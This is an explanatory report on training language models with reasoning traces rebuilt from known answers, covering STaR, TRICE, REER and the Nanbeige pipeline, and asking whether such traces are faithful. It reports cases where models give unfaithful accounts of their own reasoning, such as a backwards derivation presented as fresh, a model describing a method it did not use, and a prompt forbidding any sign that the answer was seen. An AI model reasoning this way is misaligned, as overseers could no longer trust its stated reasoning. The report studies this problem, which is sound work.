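# Reasoning traces rebuilt from final answers: how they are made, what training on them does, and whether they show how the answer was reached

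## What is a rebuilt reasoning trace, and why train on one?

A rebuilt reasoning trace is step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes when given both a question and its finished answer. Developers produce these traces in bulk because they want to train other models on worked reasoning, and many of the best answers they have don't include any. Whether training on the traces works is a separate question from whether they bear any relation to how a person or model reached the answer.

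An example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) serves to show the difference. What is the perimeter of a right triangle whose legs (the two sides that meet at the right angle) measure 5 cm and 12 cm? The answer is 30 cm. A model that starts from the question alone might write:

> The perimeter is the sum of all three sides, and I have two of them. By Pythagoras the square of the third is 25 + 144 = 169, so that side is 13 cm. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

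A model that has "30 cm" in its input as well might write:

> The three sides have to add up to 30. The legs total 17, which leaves 13 for the third side. This checks out because 25 + 144 = 169, which is 13 squared. So the perimeter is 30 cm.

The passage that starts from the question is a forward trace, which some papers call a blind trace. The passage that starts from 30 is a rebuilt trace, and the model that writes it is the reconstruction model. Every step in the rebuilt trace is correct, but it starts from the answer, which someone solving the problem wouldn't have yet. A model that learned to start this way would have no starting point for a new triangle.

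Real rebuilt traces are rarely so blunt, but some come close. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace about football fans in which the model writes that its thought process "aligns perfectly with the structure and content of the assistant's provided response".

### How models learn from traces

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. When the text includes intermediate steps before the answer, researchers call those steps a chain of thought or a reasoning trace.

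The steps help because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for users of its Claude models, explains that a model answering in one pass has to get everything right at the first attempt, without scratch work or a change of approach. Once "169" is part of the text, the model only has to find a square root.

Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example outputs. It adjusts the model's weights so that each token of an example becomes more probable, given the tokens before it. If the examples come from another model, this is a form of distillation, where the model that supplies the examples is called the teacher and the model that learns from them is called the student. Distillation can also use the teacher's token probabilities directly, or outputs the model itself produced when given a richer prompt.

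*The Kinetics of Reasoning*, a study of how small models acquire multi-step inference, writes down what changes when the examples include a trace. With Q for the question, R for the trace and A for the answer, training on answers alone raises log P(A | Q), the log-probability of the answer given the question. Training on trace and answer together raises a sum, as *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) sets out:

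log P(R | Q) + log P(A | Q, R)

In the triangle case, training on the answer alone teaches the model to go straight from the question to "30". The model has to do the squaring, adding and root-taking internally, and the example doesn't show how. When the trace is included, the model is also trained on each of these small steps, and the last step is only to add three numbers.

Training on traces as well as answers can give much better results than training on answers alone. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose traces are public. Before training, the student scored 28.3% on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. Training on R1's answers alone lowered its score to 21.6%, while training on R1's traces and answers raised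 it to 43.7%. Traces don't always help. A student from the Llama family scored 13.1% on a programming benchmark before training and about 10% afterwards, whether it was trained on answers or on full traces. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a mathematical style of reasoning clashes with what coding tasks require.

### Token probability, entropy and perplexity

Much of the evidence on rebuilt traces consists of measurements on a model's probabilities, and three quantities recur.

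A model divides a total probability of 1 among the possible next tokens, and a token's probability is its share. After the triangle question and the words "The perimeter is", for example, a model might give "30" a probability of 0.5, "17" (the sum of the legs) 0.25 and "60" (their product) 0.25.

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Each option contributes its probability times the base-2 logarithm of one over that probability, so the entropy in the example is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If adding the answer to the model's input raises the probability of "30" to 0.9 and lowers the other two to 0.05 each, the entropy drops to about 0.57 bits, leaving much less uncertainty about which option the model will produce.

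Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the text's tokens. If the answer consists of the two tokens "30" and "cm", with probabilities 0.5 and 0.32, their geometric mean is the square root of 0.16, or 0.4, and the perplexity is 2.5. If a good trace in front of the answer raises both probabilities to 0.8, the perplexity falls to 1.25. Some methods for building traces count a trace as good when it lowers the known answer's perplexity in this way.

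### Why so many answers lack a trace

People wrote most of the world's good text, and they rarely recorded the thinking behind it. A research paper reports the result and leaves out most of the false starts. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, describe web text as the compressed end product of a long thought process. Fiction leaves out the thinking too. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, gathered stories from an online writing forum and classics from Project Gutenberg, none of which includes the writer's deliberations.

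Even in mathematics datasets, human-written solutions are short by current standards. *CHIMERA* by Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reports that they average 52 words in GSM8K, a standard set of school problems, and 90 words in MATH, a competition-level set. Model-written solutions in OpenThoughts-114K, which include the reasoning, average about 3,900 words.

Ruan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini fill such gaps in mathematical web pages by inserting missing background and reasoning, then continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the result. The model scored 25.4% on MATH, compared with 5.7% after training on the same amount of raw text. A version trained on step-by-step paraphrases scored 19.4%, so most of the gain did not depend on inferring the thoughts behind the text. Some of the gain may also come from mathematical knowledge already in GPT-4o-mini.

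Revision can also lose a trace. The *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) observes that repeated rewriting often disrupts or loses the original chain of thought. In the data pipeline of Peng and colleagues, for example, a model writes several answers to one query, scores them, merges the strongest parts into new candidates, and repeats the process. The final text may well be better than every early attempt, but none of those attempts contains the reasoning that leads to it.

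Some models do reason at length, but their developers hide the text from users. OpenAI offers summaries in place of the raw reasoning, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*, and Anthropic returns a summary or nothing.

Developers can sometimes get reasoning traces without reconstructing them. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 write problems with short answers, had an open model solve each problem from scratch, and fine-tuned only on the traces that ended in the right answer. This works only if someone can check the answer and the model can find it. Reconstruction is most attractive when the output can't be marked right or wrong, as with a short story, or when the model can't solve the problem and so produces no usable trace.

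### Forward and rebuilt traces in symbols

P(R | Q) is the distribution of forward traces, the probability of each possible trace given the question. P(R | Q, A) is the distribution of rebuilt traces, where the answer is given too. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes how a closed model draws a trace and an answer together, the user receives only the answer, and a reconstruction model draws a substitute trace from the question and answer. The student therefore trains on samples from P(R | Q, A), but in use it has to reason from Q alone and produce samples from P(R | Q). Peng and colleagues call this gap between the two distributions a train-inference mismatch.

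Probability theory does connect the two. By Bayes' rule,

P(R | Q, A) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R) / P(A | Q)

Ideal rebuilt traces follow the distribution of forward traces, reweighted by how likely each is to lead to the answer. Suppose 60% of a model's forward traces on the triangle use Pythagoras and end in 30, and 30% forget the third side and end in 17. The remaining 10% multiply the legs and halve the product, which gives the triangle's area. That is the wrong quantity, but for this triangle it also happens to be 30. Conditioning on the correct answer removes the traces that end in 17, which raises the share of Pythagoras traces from 60% to about 86% and the share of area traces from 10% to about 14%.

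A real reconstruction model continues a text that contains the answer, rather than carrying out this reweighting. It can produce an opening that almost no forward trace would contain, such as "the three sides have to add up to 30". Ruan and colleagues therefore treat the thoughts that a prompted model supplies as a substitute for the true conditional distribution.

### Valid, useful, plausible, faithful

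People praise traces for several properties, and a trace can have some of them without the others. The area trace ends in the right number and might satisfy a hurried reader, but it does not derive the perimeter.

A trace is valid if its steps derive the answer from the question. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used a program to check the validity of traces for artificial word problems, where the dependencies between quantities are known. They trained small models on valid traces only. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those invalid traces had correct syntax and arithmetic but combined the wrong quantities.

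A trace is useful if training on it makes the student better at answering. Puduppully and colleagues damaged the training traces to test how much usefulness depends on validity. A model trained on traces with 10% of the tokens shuffled answered 60.1% of the longest problems correctly, against 58.0% for the model trained on clean data, even though none of its traces passed the check. A model trained on traces from unrelated problems still answered 82% of problems within the familiar range correctly, mostly because short problems dominate that range, but only about 17% of the longest ones, close to the score for always guessing zero. A useful trace can therefore be invalid, but its content still matters for long problems.

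*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding, regardless of how the answer was actually produced.

Faithfulness concerns what caused the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model's stated reasoning explains its actual process for answering. Barez and colleagues give four conditions for this. The steps must matter, so that changing one can change the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on the steps and not on some unstated factor. The trace must disclose every critical cause, though not every internal computation. And the reasoning should be sound. This last condition fits the list less well and is closer to validity, because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues also say that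 it is not strict.

### Three meanings of "how the answer was reached"

A claim that a trace is faithful has to specify what the trace is faithful to. This is usually obvious for a forward trace, which is meant to reflect the computation of the model that wrote the trace and then the answer. A rebuilt trace could be faithful to any of three things, and a claim that holds for one can fail for the others.

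One process a rebuilt trace might match is that of whoever first produced the answer, such as a novelist or a closed model with a hidden trace. Researchers who rebuild traces tend to claim little about this match. Wang and colleagues look for reasoning that "could have produced" a given text. Zhang and colleagues write that their traces are useful for training a student model whether or not they match the hidden reasoning. A match is more likely when few routes lead to the answer, as in the triangle example, than for a story that a writer could have planned in many ways.

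Another is the computation of the reconstruction model. The most important fact about that computation is that the answer was in the input, and a trace that reads like a fresh derivation leaves this out. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a multi-step derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

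The last computation is the student's, when it later answers a new question without being shown the answer. The student has learned to write a certain kind of text, and whether that text describes what it computes has to be tested. The two can differ even in simple arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to add 36 and 59, it relied partly on a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when asked how it got the result, it described the school method of carrying digits.

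A rebuilt trace may thus be valid, useful and plausible without being faithful to any of the three. Suppose the reconstruction model is given "30 cm" and writes out the textbook derivation using Pythagoras' theorem. The steps are correct, a reader would accept them, and a student model could learn a general method from them. But the person who supplied the answer may have just remembered that 5, 12 and 13 go together, the reconstruction model may have picked its steps because they lead to 30, and the student may later produce the same derivation while recalling the result from its training data.

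## How does a model write reasoning towards an answer it already has?

The simplest method is to put the answer in the prompt and ask the model for the reasoning. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built this step into *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), a training loop in which a model learns from traces it wrote itself. At the time, developers who wanted worked reasoning could pay people to write it or generate it from hand-made templates, which work only for problems with a known general solution. Datasets of questions and answers without reasoning were much easier to get.

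### The STaR loop

The loop needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with correct answers, and a few worked examples, such as ten. Each round has five steps:

1. Show the model the worked examples and a question, and let it write a trace and an answer. Do this for every question.
2. Keep the traces that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and let the model write a new trace. Keep it if it ends in the correct answer.
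4. Delete the hint, so that the example looks as if the model had reasoned from the question alone.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on all the traces kept in this round.

The fine-tuned model then writes the traces for the next round, and the loop runs until scores stop improving.

The hint can be as simple as the word "CORRECT" next to an answer option. In one example in the prompt, it marks "grocery cart" as the answer to where you put your grapes just before checking out. According to the trace below it, the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and a cart makes the most sense among the options.

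Without step 3, the model trains only on questions it can already solve, and it stops improving once it solves no new ones. Zelikman and colleagues call this hinted step "rationalization". Step 2 collects forward traces and step 3 collects rebuilt ones, but after step 4 nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

### How much the hints helped

Zelikman and colleagues tested the loop on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Their tasks included CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

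| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

Most of the improvement over training on answers came from the forward traces. Hints added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA, where rebuilt traces covered 8.5% of the training questions. Rebuilt traces covered only 0.5% of the questions in GSM8K, so GPT-J rarely wrote a trace that ended in the right answer even when it was given that answer. The 0.6-point difference on GSM8K is hard to attribute to the hints because the run that used them also lasted ten more rounds.

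The third task was adding two numbers of up to five digits, with the working written out digit by digit. STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, against 76.3% for a model trained on answers alone. Here the hints mainly made learning faster. Accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round with hints. The model could also learn several lengths at once, whereas without hints it generally had to master one length before it made progress on the next.

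### Right answers with bad reasoning

STaR's filter checks only the final answer. Zelikman and colleagues assume that traces with correct answers are better than traces with wrong ones. This is reasonable on average, but they also list many exceptions. In one, the question describes a squirrel running up to its home and asks where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and that the answer is therefore "tree".

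Another question asks where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. The dataset's answer is "train station". In its trace, the model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then concluded "train station". In these experiments, some training examples kept their hints, and the model appeared to have learned that the final answer always matches the hint, whatever the reasoning before it.

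How much the filter catches depends on the task. In long addition, a mistake in the working almost always gives a wrong sum. On CommonsenseQA, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and simple heuristics such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question reach about 30%. Zelikman and colleagues warn that tasks that are often answered correctly by luck, such as yes-or-no decisions, produce many poor traces, and they leave open how to filter these out.

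The researchers also tried replacing hints with more varied sampling, generating forward traces until one reached the correct answer. This made the models worse because more traces reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning. In the addition task, the working that the model learned to write eventually became meaningless.

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) applied a similar loop to a task with only two possible answers. The model read two replies to a request and had to pick the one that the dataset marked as preferred. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on its own traces with correct verdicts barely changed its accuracy, which went from 67.8% to 67.4%. When training also made traces with wrong verdicts less probable, accuracy rose to 73.9%. Training on correct traces alone may have had little effect partly because random guesses pass the filter half the time, though the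 experiment did not isolate this cause.

### The ideal rebuilt trace

As in the triangle example, ideal rebuilt traces follow the distribution of forward traces, reweighted by how likely each is to lead to the answer. Statisticians call this reweighted distribution the posterior, and they call a quantity like R, which affects the data but doesn't appear in it, a latent variable. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat training on reasoning as a problem of this kind. The aim is to raise the total probability of the correct answer over all possible traces:

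P(A | Q) = Σ P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R), summed over every trace R

Suppose a model faces a question with four options. A fifth of its forward traces are sound derivations, which reach the correct answer with probability 0.9 (the rest contain a slip at the end). The other four fifths are guesses written up as reasoning, and these are correct with probability 0.25. Out of 1,000 traces, 200 are sound and 180 of those end correctly, while 800 are guesses and 200 of those end correctly. The share of sound traces among those with the correct answer is

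0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.18 / 0.38 ≈ 47%

Giving a model the answer has raised the share of sound traces from 20% to 47%, but most traces that pass the filter are still guesses.

The share of sound traces depends heavily on how many answers are possible. With two options, guesses are right half the time and the share falls to 31%. If the answer is a number that a guess gets right once in a hundred tries, the share rises to 96%. In practice, Phan and colleagues also found that correct answers with wrong reasoning were much less common on GSM8K, where answers are numbers, than on multiple-choice tasks.

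Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, prove that conditioning on the answer always helps in one specific sense. Call the probability that a trace leads to the correct answer its utility. If forward traces have an average utility of μ, then traces from the posterior have an average utility of

μ + (variance of the utility) / μ

In the example, μ is 0.38 and the variance is about 0.068, so the average utility rises to about 0.56. The gain relative to μ is largest when there are a few good traces among many bad ones.

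Lin and colleagues describe conditioning on the answer as making sound reasoning more likely and flawed reasoning less likely. The proof doesn't establish this, because utility measures only how probable a trace makes the answer. A trace that asserts the correct option without argument has a utility of 1. Conditioning on the answer multiplies that trace's probability by 1/0.38, or about 2.6, but multiplies the probability of the sound derivations by only 0.9/0.38, or about 2.4. Methods that search for traces that lower the answer's perplexity have the same weakness.

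### Why STaR only approximates the ideal

In rejection sampling, a model samples traces from the question alone and keeps those that end correctly. The kept traces follow the posterior exactly. STaR's second step resembles this method. The drawback is the number of attempts, which averages 1/P(A | Q) per kept trace. That is fewer than three in the example but a thousand for a question the model answers correctly 0.1% of the time.

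STaR makes one attempt per question in each round, always taking the most probable next token. This keeps out some lucky guesses, but it also means the model never produces a sound derivation if its most probable opening leads to a guess. The hinted traces in step 3 depart further from the ideal because the model generates them with the answer in its prompt, and STaR filters them without correcting for the resulting change in distribution.

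STaR also tends to neglect hard questions. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the loop maximising roughly the probability of a correct answer rather than its logarithm. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so a question the model solves 1% of the time gets a hundredth of the weight it would have under the logarithm. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same bias towards easy questions in fine-tuning on filtered samples generally, and in GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method for reasoning models.

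### Why a prompt does not solve the problem

A language model can't draw from the posterior directly, because it writes one token at a time. To choose the first token of a trace with the right probability, it would have to compute how likely each candidate is to lead to the answer, averaged over every possible continuation. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* that it is easy to compute the probability of a finished trace together with its question and answer, but hard to compute the token-by-token probabilities needed to write one.

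Putting the answer in the prompt gives the model the relevant information, but Hu and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee its traces will follow the posterior. Prompting can fail even for a much simpler distribution. When they asked a version of GPT-J for a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, the numbers it produced were far from uniform.

Hu and colleagues instead trained models to sample from the posterior. They used a form of reinforcement learning that aims to produce each text with a probability proportional to a score, in this case the joint probability of question, trace and answer. One test used five-sentence stories with the fourth sentence missing, so the model had to write a sentence that led to a known ending. GPT-4 rated the trained model's sentences 3.4 on average, compared with 2.4 for a prompted model's. Both models were versions of GPT-2 Large, which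 is very small by current standards, and the gap could be much narrower for a current model.

### Sampling more carefully

Phan and colleagues' method, TRICE, makes little use of hints. It stores one trace for each training question. At every step the model writes a new trace from the question alone, which replaces the stored one only if it reaches the correct answer. The model trains on the stored traces that reach the correct answer, so a hard question can keep contributing to training even when the latest attempt fails. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that approach a distribution through repeated small updates. A full version of TRICE also trains the model to make failed attempts less probable.

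In tests with PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, TRICE averaged 72.8% on the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and an adapted version of STaR averaged 62.0%. On GSM8K, TRICE scored 74.7% and STaR 53.5%, but plain rejection sampling scored higher than both, at 77.9%. By the end of training, TRICE had found a trace with the correct answer for about 99% of the training questions on both benchmarks, compared with 92% for STaR on BIG-Bench Hard and 80% on GSM8K.

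For BIG-Bench Hard, Phan and colleagues initially filled the store with traces the model wrote with the answer as a hint. They dropped the hints on GSM8K because starting from hinted traces slowed learning and worsened the results. They suggest that seeing the answer may sometimes encourage the model to write untrustworthy explanations.

Another approach keeps the hinted traces but corrects for where they came from. Write q(R | Q, A) for the distribution that the hinted model actually produces. Each of its traces then gets an importance weight:

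w = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R) / q(R | Q, A)

Suppose a hinted model in the four-option example writes a sound derivation only 10% of the time and a guess written up as a derivation the other 90%. If all traces of one kind are alike, each sound trace has a weight of 0.18/0.1 = 1.8 and each guess a weight of 0.20/0.9, or about 0.22. If we draw a very large number of traces and pick one with probability proportional to its weight, the share of sound traces rises to the ideal 47%. If we draw only four, it rises to about 26%.

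Ruan and colleagues apply this procedure, with four draws, to thoughts that a model generates for web text. The preceding text serves as the question and the next passage as the answer. A thought gets more weight if it is probable before the passage is seen and helps to predict the passage, and less if it is obvious once the passage is known. They then train the model on the selected thoughts and repeat. A 1.1-billion-parameter model kept improving for at least three rounds.

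These weights become unreliable for long traces because they multiply a ratio for every token. If each token of a 2,000-token trace is 1% less probable without the hint than with it, the ratio for the whole trace is about two in a billion. Shorter traces therefore tend to get larger weights. When Phan and colleagues trained a hinted model with such weights, its traces sometimes shrank until they were empty. Zhou and colleagues replace the product of the ratios with their geometric mean, which is more stable but no longer targets the posterior exactly.

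With careful tuning, Phan and colleagues could sometimes prevent the empty traces, but then the hinted model began pasting in the answer. One problem concerned a house bought for $80,000, with $50,000 of repairs that raised its value by 150%. The model took the new value to be $120,000, calculated a profit of −$10,000, and then gave the correct answer of $70,000, which contradicted its reasoning. Measurements from one training run suggest that this was typical. On average, the hint made the reasoning about 1.8 times as probable and the final answer more than 10^18 times as probable. (Phan and colleagues report these as divergences of 0.61 and 42.5 nats, which are averages of the logarithm of the ratio.) So the model was hardly using the answer to guide its reasoning.

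Zhou and colleagues instead train their hinted model to reproduce traces that the ordinary model wrote from the question alone, without seeing the answer. They give more weight to traces that more often lead to a correct answer.

*RAVR* and similar methods add a penalty that keeps hinted and question-only traces close together. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) points out that, even with this penalty, improving the hinted traces is not guaranteed to improve reasoning from the question alone.

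### A probable route is not a record

Suppose a reconstruction model could sample perfectly from the posterior. In the four-option example, if a model guessed the correct answer and its trace was then lost, the rebuilt trace would still be a sound derivation 47% of the time. If the lost and rebuilt traces are independent draws from the posterior, both are sound 22% of the time and both are guesses 28% of the time, so they show the same kind of reasoning only about half the time. Better sampling can't improve on this, because the question and answer contain no further information about which trace came before the answer.

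The calculation also assumes that whoever produced the answer reasons like the model that rebuilds the trace. If the answers came from an expert who derives 90% of them soundly and guesses the rest, 97% of the expert's correct answers were soundly derived. A model that rebuilds the traces based on how it would reason itself would still present 53% of these correct answers as guesses.

Developers often ask for something other than a sample from the posterior. For example, the prompt that Lin and colleagues use tells the model to write a monologue that reads as a "genuine, first-encounter, real-time discovery" and forbids any hint that it saw the answer. They also gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the answers to 50 hard questions that it had failed in all of eight attempts. It then wrote reasoning for more than half of them that a GPT-5 judge considered logically coherent and free of any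 sign that the answer had been available. Such traces may well be good training material, but they can't show how the model found the answers, because it had failed to find them on its own.

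## How do current training pipelines add reasoning to finished answers?

Two teams have documented ways to rebuild traces in bulk without sampling from the posterior. Nanbeige, the language model lab of the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, trained a model to write a trace that fits a given answer. Wang and colleagues had an ordinary model draft a trace and then rewrite it piece by piece, keeping the changes that made the answer easier to predict.

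### Nanbeige4-3B: improve the answer, then write the reasoning

Nanbeige4-3B is an open model with 3 billion parameters, released in late 2025. According to the *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report*, the team first fine-tuned it on about 30 million problems in mathematics, science and code. A second round used a broader mix of roughly 40% mathematical and scientific reasoning, 30% general questions and writing, 20% agent tasks (in which a model uses tools over several steps) and 10% coding. The rebuilt traces were used in this second round. Many of its requests have no single right answer, so a filter like STaR's would have no correct answer to check against.

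The pipeline has six steps:

1. **Checklist.** For each instruction, the system picks criteria from a fixed pool, such as correctness, completeness, executability and safety. It turns them into concrete points to check.
2. **Candidates.** The system chooses the teacher model that does best on this instruction. That teacher and the current version of the model in training both write answers.
3. **Cross-evaluation.** An evaluation model compares the candidates and scores them against the checklist. Its feedback lists errors, missing steps and possible improvements.
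4. **Revision.** The model in training rewrites the answer in response to the feedback, and the cycle of writing, review and revision repeats.
5. **Reconstruction.** A separate "chain-completion model" receives the instruction and the final answer. It writes a short summary of the reasoning, then a full trace that agrees with the answer.
6. **Training example.** The full trace and the final answer together become the text that the student learns to produce.

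Suppose the instruction is to write a Python function that removes duplicates from a list without changing the order. One candidate converts the list to a set, which loses the order. Another checks each item against all the items kept so far, which is correct but slow for long lists. The evaluation model identifies both problems, and the revised answer uses a dictionary, which is fast and keeps the order.

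No trace from this process leads to the final answer. The reasoning behind the first candidate supports using a set, and the reasoning behind the second supports using a loop. The idea of a dictionary came up only in response to another model's criticism. The chain-completion model receives none of this reasoning or criticism. It might write that order matters, that a set would lose it, and that a dictionary is therefore the better choice. A programmer could well reason this way, but the process did not reach the answer through this reasoning.

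Step 5 includes a summary because the team found that writing it first "improves followability". The technical report gives no measurement of this and doesn't describe the data used to train the chain-completion model. An obvious source would be forward traces from existing reasoning models. A developer could take a question, trace and answer, move the answer into the input, and train the model to reproduce the trace. Zhou and colleagues train their hinted model in a similar way.

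### Keeping the failed attempts instead

Nanbeige's refinement loop draws on *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025), a report by the Chinese technology company Tencent on a 560-billion-parameter model. Tencent had a panel of judge models compare replies from several of its models. Human experts then studied the comparisons for weaknesses, and annotators wrote better answers to train the next version on. Tencent doesn't mention rebuilding any traces in this loop.

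Tencent used another procedure for mathematics and other reasoning problems. A model first tries to solve the problem with brief reasoning. If its answer is wrong, a stronger reasoning model receives the problem and the failed attempt and continues from there, and this repeats until the answer is correct. The training example contains all the failed attempts followed by the successful one, so this form of revision preserves the record of how the answer was reached.

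Tencent converts the stronger model's reasoning into a shorter style, so the result isn't an exact transcript. But its mistakes are ones a model really made, in the order it made them. The procedure depends on being able to tell when an answer is correct, which Nanbeige can't do for a piece of writing.

### What the 16% gain measures

Nanbeige reports that adding refinement and reconstruction raised the model's score on Arena-Hard v2 by 16%, with no loss of reasoning ability. Arena-Hard v2 is a set of difficult user requests, with replies judged by a language model.

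The team doesn't give the scores before and after, so the 16% could be a relative gain or a gain in points. The team's report on its next model lists a score of 45.5 for Nanbeige4-3B after fine-tuning. If that version included the new steps, a relative gain of 16% implies a starting score of about 39, while a gain of 16 points implies about 30.

The figure also reflects the combined effect of refinement and reconstruction. To separate them, the team would have needed to train one model on refined answers with rebuilt traces and another on the same answers without traces, or with traces from another source, but it reports no such comparison. Refinement alone could account for much of the gain, because the judge reads the final reply and the student is learning from better replies. The rebuilt trace may still be necessary, since a model meant to reason before answering needs examples that contain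 both reasoning and an answer.

The team also writes that its examples "significantly outperform those generated via rejection sampling". This comparison is the most relevant to whether reconstruction is worth the effort, but the team gives no figures for it.

### What happened to the step in later models

In *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026), Yang, Peng and colleagues kept both steps for the next model. They increased the number of revision rounds and trained a stronger reconstruction model to produce "cleaner and more faithful reasoning traces from refined answers". They don't report a measure of faithfulness. The phrase "from refined answers" suggests that by "faithful" they mean that the traces match the answers more closely, which is consistency rather than faithfulness as this report uses the term.

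From the first model to the second, the score after fine-tuning rose from 45.5 to 62.0 on LiveCodeBench V6, a programming test, and from 45.5 to 60.2 on Arena-Hard v2. On Multi-Challenge, which tests long conversations, it rose only from 42.6 to 44.4. The team had also added more code and harder problems to the training data, and a third stage of fine-tuning on texts of up to 256,000 tokens. Any of these changes could have produced the gains, and the programming gain may come more from the added code than from better traces.

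*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the report by Yang, Huang and colleagues on the next model, doesn't mention refinement or reconstruction. It concentrates on agent tasks, and its method for software tasks produces forward traces, nearly the opposite of reconstruction. The team takes a real code change from GitHub, restores the project to its state before the change, and asks several AI agents to make the change themselves. The original change is a finished answer from which a model could rebuild reasoning, but the team hides it from the agents, along with the tests used for grading, and keeps only the runs whose code passes those tests.

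Successful runs can still contain mistakes. The team leaves the faulty steps in the text but doesn't train the model to reproduce them, so that it learns to recover from errors without learning to make them. A rebuilt trace can't teach this unless the reconstruction model invents a mistake and a correction.

It isn't clear that Nanbeige has stopped reconstructing traces. Agent data made up only 5.7% of the training tokens in the first of the model's three fine-tuning stages, but 68.9% in the last. Reasoning in science, engineering and mathematics made up 82.7% of the first stage, and the team doesn't explain how it obtained those traces. The model card doesn't make this clear either.

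### REER: search for a trace that predicts the answer

Wang and colleagues designed a method called Reverse-Engineered Reasoning (REER) for open-ended writing. They posted it in September 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

REER judges a trace by how far it lowers the perplexity of the known answer. The aim is to find

R* = the trace R that minimises PPL(A | Q, R)

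PPL stands for perplexity. Because the answer is fixed, the trace with the lowest perplexity also has the highest P(A | Q, R). By Bayes' rule, the ideal probability of a trace is proportional to P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R). REER's score includes only the second factor, so it doesn't penalise a trace that nobody would think of without having seen the answer. Keeping the traces natural is left to the model that proposes them, which is given the answer.

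No one can search through all possible traces, so Wang and colleagues start from a complete draft and improve it locally:

1. **Draft.** A model sees the question and the known answer and writes a full thought process. The method divides this into segments.
2. **Propose.** For one segment at a time, the model writes alternative versions with more detail and reflection. It sees the question, the known answer and the rest of the trace.
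3. **Score and select.** The method puts each alternative into the trace and computes the perplexity of the known answer. It keeps the version with the lowest perplexity. The old segment also competes, so the perplexity can never rise.
4. **Stop.** The search ends when the perplexity falls below a set threshold or after a maximum number of rounds.

The prompt for step 3 leaves out the known answer, unlike the prompts that produce the drafts and alternatives. It has to, because otherwise the scoring model could predict the answer's text by copying it, and almost any trace would get a good score.

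For each candidate, the search only calculates the probabilities of an existing text, which takes much less compute than training a model or writing a new story. Wang and colleagues generated the traces with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, so they didn't need reasoning from a closed model.

### One selection step

Suppose a user asks for a one-line story about a lighthouse, and the known answer is "The lamp stayed dark". The draft trace contains the segment "I'll set the story at a lighthouse." The model proposes two alternatives, and the scoring model gives the four words of the answer the following (invented) probabilities:

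| Segment in the trace | The | lamp | stayed | dark | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll set the story at a lighthouse." | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.98 |
| "Maybe a storm drives a ship onto the rocks." | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.62 |
| "Maybe the light fails on the one night it matters." | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.24 |

For the last row, the product of the probabilities is 0.04. Its fourth root is about 0.447, and one divided by that is 2.24. This is the lowest perplexity, so the idea of a failing light replaces the original segment. The storm would also be a good idea for a story, but its perplexity is higher because it doesn't lead to this one.

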